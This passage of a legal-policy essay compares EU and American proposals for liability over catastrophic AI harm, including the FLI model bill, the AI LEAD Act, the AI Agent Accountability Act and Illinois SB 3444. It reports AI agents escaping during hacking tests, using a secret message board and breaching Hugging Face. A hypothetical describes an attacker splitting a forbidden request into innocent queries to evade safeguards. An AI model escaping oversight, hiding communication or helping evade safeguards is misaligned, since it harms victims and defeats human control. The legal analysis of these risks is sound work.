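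Outcomes already matter under the Act, though less openly. When an authority sets a fine under Article 99, it considers how many people the breach affected and how badly. The hindsight experiments also suggest that after 120 deaths, officials would be quicker to decide that a risk had been foreseeable. A no-fault order can cost more than a fine. If the ambulance system earned €200 million a year, withdrawing it would cost the company more than the maximum fine of €60 million. The possibility of such an order gives even a fully compliant provider some reason to look for unknown dangers.

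The strongest reason to keep fines tied to breaches may be that outcome-based fines would discourage companies from reporting incidents. Under the present rules, an ambulance company that has complied with the Act risks no fine by reporting the deaths, although the report may help the families sue. Under an outcome-based fine of €60 million, a company that reported the deaths would have to pay. If the fine for hiding the incident was another €60 million, a company that cared only about money would stay quiet unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 50 per cent. The 120 deaths would be known, but people might blame them on the heat rather than the software.

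Authorities can already consider whether a company reported its own breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. An outcome-based system could go further and cancel the fine for any incident that the provider reported promptly. But it would then mostly punish companies for concealing incidents, and regulators can punish concealment without fining anyone for an unforeseeable harm.

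## American bills on catastrophic AI harm: strict liability, fault tests and a liability shield

The EU has already settled when a developer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but American legislators are still considering conflicting proposals. The strictest would make frontier developers pay for any catastrophe their models cause, and the most lenient would protect them from liability for some catastrophes even if they were careless. Other bills fall between these and would base liability on what a developer knew, or should have known, about its model.

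### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The strictest proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it.

The bill covers companies that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Such a company would be strictly liable if its model caused 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It could not argue that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. California's 2025 law rules out only the argument that the model acted autonomously.

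The bill also declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims would not have to persuade a judge that it meets the Restatement's requirement of a foreseeable and highly significant risk. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

The bill adds up deaths over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so the hundred deaths need not come from one disaster. If 100 people died in separate incidents within a year, and their families could prove that one company's chatbots had caused the deaths, the company would be strictly liable for all of them. A family that sued after the fiftieth death would not know whether strict liability applied to its case.

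If one frontier developer trained a model and another retrained it, victims could collect full damages from either company, which could then recover a share from the other. This protects victims if one of the two is insolvent. Businesses that only use the model would owe nothing under the bill, but victims could still sue them for negligence.

The bill's clause on open-weight models reintroduces foreseeability. Developers of these models publish the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run and alter it. They would be strictly liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. This would give something very close to a foreseeability defence to companies that release models they can never recall, but none to companies that keep models on their own servers, where they can monitor and withdraw them. Victims could try to rely on the bill's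 general clause instead, but a court would probably apply the more specific one.

How much this helps open-weight developers depends on how the court describes the harm. An attack by someone who has removed the model's safeguards is foreseeable for almost any capable open-weight model, but a strange new failure in a version that a third party has retrained may not be foreseeable.

The bill's larger weakness is that it does not require insurance, so the developer with $10 billion in the worked example would still skip the testing. It also leaves out Weil's punitive damages for near misses. A developer whose model almost killed 100 people would therefore owe nothing under the bill.

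One clause might make insurance harder to buy. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill. The clause is meant to stop developers from passing the cost to their customers, but it could also void liability insurance, because an insurance policy is a promise to indemnify. A court would probably not apply the clause to insurance, but a legislature that adopts the bill should exempt insurers explicitly.

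In New Jersey, where *Beshada* still applies to asbestos, a separate bill called A5607 would apply strict liability to chatbots.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems of any size. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill includes a strict liability claim as well as negligence, though it is often described as a negligence bill.

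Victims who claim careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Those who claim missing warnings would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given the science of the time. This warnings rule is the opposite of *Beshada* and is harder on victims than *Feldman*, which made the manufacturer prove that the risk was not knowable.

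The strict liability claim covers a system in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. The use or misuse must be foreseeable, but the failure need not be. As under the EU Directive, the families in the insulin case would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the cancellations.

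Plaintiffs would still have to show that the model was defective, and the bill does not define a defective condition for this claim. Much of the bill's wording comes from the Restatement of 1965, which courts have interpreted in different ways. Some judges might consider only the risks that the developer could have foreseen when deciding whether the model was defective, which would remove much of the difference between the two kinds of claim.

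Other parts of the bill would help victims of surprising failures. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", although it confusingly lists these under features that are "intended or known". In a design claim, a court could also infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar inference for negligence.

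The bill also covers financial injury, which would remove one obstacle for a company in Hugging Face's position. But its rules on defective products refer to the time of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI had not sold the research model behind most of the breach.

If the developer is insolvent, a business that used the model may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The pharmacies in the insulin case could therefore have to pay for a flaw they could not have found. The rule helps the families and gives the pharmacies a reason to check whether the developer is insured before they buy. It is the reverse of the model bill, which exempts such businesses, and of the 1998 law that protected suppliers of implant materials.

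Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* notes that the Act would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the injury happened earlier, and that this raises concerns about fairness. Covering earlier injuries also weakens the argument that liability encourages developers to take more care, since a new law cannot change how they acted before it passed.

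*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected to the whole approach and predicted that this and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The evidence from implants gives that prediction some support, because the bill would make it easier to sue over ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes, and many small suits drove DuPont away.

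### What developers know about their agents' hacking

Hawley's second bill followed the Hugging Face breach. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to the companies that build AI agents and the people who run them.

According to MeriTalk, developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Users would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking.

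This would settle in advance how broadly a court should describe the danger. A developer could be liable if it had reason to know that its agent could hack, even if nobody could have foreseen a secret message board or an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they escaped, so it could hardly claim ignorance, and the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A developer that avoided running such tests could also be liable, because it might still have had reason to know.

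The existing Act fits these cases badly. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that the Act's recklessness provision might cover a company that disables an agent's safeguards and leaves it connected to a network. But that provision applies only if someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that this intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing.

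Hawley had earlier proposed a more lenient standard, under which companies would be liable for designing agents "in a reckless fashion" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, whereas a company can have reason to know of a danger that it never noticed. The announced bill therefore seems closer to negligence.

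That standard is reasonable for damages but harsh for prison sentences, which Murphy says company heads could face. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants at a panel in Washington warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). If so, prosecutors might seldom use the bill's criminal provisions, and its civil ones would matter more.

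At a Senate hearing the day before Hawley's announcement, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans present were more concerned about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst, for example, acknowledged fears about the technology but said the country had to keep innovating.

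This argument is stronger against rules that delay every release than against damages for the few releases that go badly wrong. Liability could still slow American developers if it led them to withhold useful models, as in the worked example. Chinese companies that sold models in the United States would face the same claims, but victims might find it harder to collect from them.

On 7 October, a House Democrat proposed another bill, which was still a draft. It would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Grande (2026) in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

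As of 9 November, Dickinson Wright had found no federal statute on liability for AI agents. The AI LEAD Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them in its last few weeks. Their sponsors could reintroduce them.

### The Illinois shield

The most lenient proposal came from Illinois in February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its test results.

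A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from the model either helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. The best argument for the bill is that developers would get certainty in exchange for openness. Ramakrishnan worries that developers will keep quiet about dangers, and they would have less reason to do so if publishing their test results protected them from liability.

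The bill would also make it easier for developers to operate in many states. A developer could qualify by accepting the EU's requirements, letting a federal agency evaluate its models, or complying with a similar law in another state. At the hearing, Jarrett Catlin of the industry group TechNet complained that smaller companies struggle to follow differing state laws. That is a good argument for uniform safety rules, but developers could follow such rules and still be liable for the harm they cause.

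Anthropic opposed the bill, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). This overstates the protection, since a reckless developer would still be liable and most AI accidents are not critical harms. But Fernandez was right that a developer could publish everything the bill requires, carelessly cause a catastrophe and owe nothing.

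The bill's details make the bargain worse for the public. A developer has to follow its protocol only until it releases the model. If it then stopped the monitoring it had promised, it would keep its protection unless a court found it reckless. It would not have to publish a new protocol or report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated, so the shield would be easiest to obtain for a model whose dangers came as a surprise.

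The threshold also gives strange results. Suppose a developer is careless but not reckless, and each death leads to $10 million in damages. If its model helps someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon and nobody else is injured, the developer could owe $990 million, but it would owe nothing if the weapon killed 100.

The developer in the insulin case would probably not qualify for the protection, because misreading a delivery notice is not normally a crime. To qualify, it would have to argue that its model did something that would be criminally negligent if a person did it.

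The report that earns a developer the shield could also help victims to defeat it. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the senators that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might help novices trying to build biological weapons. If one of those models did help a novice, the victims could argue that its developer was reckless because it knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The developer would answer that it had judged the risk acceptable with its safeguards in place. The possibility that reports will be used against developers in this way could discourage the frank reporting that the bill is meant to reward.

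The Illinois Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it in committee in July. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when a new General Assembly meets in January 2027.

### Whether an audit protects a developer

In July 2026, Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires audits. An audit can help victims by creating a record of what the developer knew, but it can also help the developer show that it was careful. A clean audit, like compliance with other safety rules, would not normally be a complete defence.

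As a stronger incentive, an early version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against claims for injury and property damage. The governor signed the bill in September 2026. Unless the final text expressly gives audited developers such protection, an audit would only be evidence in their favour.

Victims of an unforeseen failure would find it hard to overcome even a rebuttable statutory presumption that an audited developer had taken reasonable care, because the audit would probably have missed the same danger as the developer. But a developer that could lose its certificate would have a reason to cooperate with its auditor long before any accident.

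### One attack under three proposals

Suppose an attacker asks a frontier model hundreds of innocent-looking questions, combines the answers to make a chemical weapon and kills 150 people in a railway station. The developer had published a safety plan and followed it, but its tests did not cover requests split up this way. The attacker is liable under any rule, but the damages come to $1.5 billion and he has only $30,000.

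Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the developer would owe the $1.5 billion regardless of its safety plan. The developer's best argument would be that the attacker, not the model, caused the deaths. The bill covers only harm "caused by" a model, whereas SB 3444 also refers to harm that a model "materially enabled". The institute cites helping to develop a bioweapon as an example of what its bill should cover, but a court would apply the bill's text.

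Foreseeability can still matter under strict liability. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable, partly because it found that such a crime was not highly extraordinary. A developer sued over a chemical attack could therefore argue that the attack was extraordinary, but this would probably fail if the developer's own safety plan covered chemical weapons.

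The AI Agent Accountability Act would not apply, because nobody hacked anything. The families would have to prove negligence under state law, and the developer would argue that it could not have foreseen this way around its safeguards. The families would reply that there was an obvious danger that an attacker would split up a forbidden request. The published plan would help the developer but would not decide the case.

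Under SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing unless the families could prove it had been reckless. The developer would have this protection only if it had followed its plan, so following the plan would help it far more than under the other two proposals.

The results change if the attacker instead orders an AI agent to shut down several hospitals' computers and 150 patients die. The table compares the two attacks.

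| Proposal | Chemical weapon | Attack on hospital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Model bill | Developer pays if the model counts as a cause | The same |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Does not apply, so developer pays only if negligent under state law | Developer is liable if it had reason to know that the agent could hack and its safeguards were not reasonable |
| SB 3444 | Developer pays only if reckless or worse | Shield probably does not apply, so developer pays if negligent |

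SB 3444 probably would not protect the developer in the hospital attack because a person directed the agent. If the agent had attacked the hospitals on its own, the developer could claim the protection. The developer would therefore be safer from lawsuits after losing control of its model than after a criminal used the model as a tool.

The patients' families might also have trouble under the AI Agent Accountability Act. The existing hacking law allows civil claims for "damage" or "loss", which it defines mainly in terms of computers, data and the cost of repairing them. The hospitals' claims would fit these definitions more easily than the families' claims, unless the new bill widens the definitions. The families could still sue for negligence.

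### Whether federal law would displace state liability

Congress can pre-empt, or remove, a victim's claim under state law, as it did with claims against suppliers of implant materials and claims about vaccine design. Pre-emption could matter more than any of the state bills, because Congress could use it to end ordinary negligence claims over AI as well.

The AI LEAD Act would do very little of this. It would override only state laws that conflict with it, and states could give victims stronger protection. A state that had enacted the model bill could probably keep it. But SB 3444 could not stop victims from bringing the new federal claim, because a state cannot block a right that Congress has created. The families in the railway station case could sue in federal court, but they would have to prove that the developer had been careless or the model defective.

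SB 3444 would also lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. If those requirements did not protect developers from lawsuits, Illinois victims would regain their ordinary negligence claims.

Congress could also displace state liability without mentioning lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a patient's heart operation. Federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices, and the US Supreme Court held that these requirements included the legal duties behind most injury claims over devices that had passed the FDA's full review. If Congress barred states from imposing requirements on AI models, a developer could argue that negligence claims were barred too, unless the law expressly preserved them.

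In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a commitment at the White House to controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it does not change what victims can claim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed giving AI labs a "liability exemption", which he said they were asking for.

### Dean Ball's case for contract

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* and worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would keep tort liability limited and rely mainly on contracts. Developers and their customers would agree beforehand who pays when something goes wrong.

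This can work well between companies. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to schedule operations, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would cost the group $40 million. Its expected loss is $400,000 a year. The developer could halve the risk by spending $100,000 a year. If the developer agreed to bear the loss, its expected cost, including that spending, would be $300,000 a year. Both companies would gain if the group paid, say, $350,000 a year more for the model, and no court would have to decide what either could have foreseen.

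But neither the people in the railway station nor the diabetics in the insulin case signed a contract with the developer. Contracts cannot settle what a developer owes to strangers, who are the main victims in most of the catastrophes legislators have in mind. A system based mainly on contract therefore still needs a rule for strangers, and whoever writes that rule would again have to decide whether foresight matters.

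Many customers have little power to negotiate. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A small clinic cannot test a frontier model for hidden flaws, so this term puts the risk on a customer that can do little to reduce it. A large hospital group may get better terms, but only if it knows enough about the danger to ask for them.

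Both the AI LEAD Act and the model bill would restrict contracts that shift or limit a developer's liability. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer could not use a contract to waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit its own liability. The model bill would also void a customer's promise to reimburse the developer for damages paid under the bill, even if the customer had caused much of the harm.

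Ball's argument is more persuasive against this second restriction. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to switch off every human check on its orders. The developer could agree if the chain promised to reimburse it for any resulting damages. The chain would then have a reason to keep the checks on, and the families would keep their full claim against the developer. Under the model bill, the developer could not enforce that promise.
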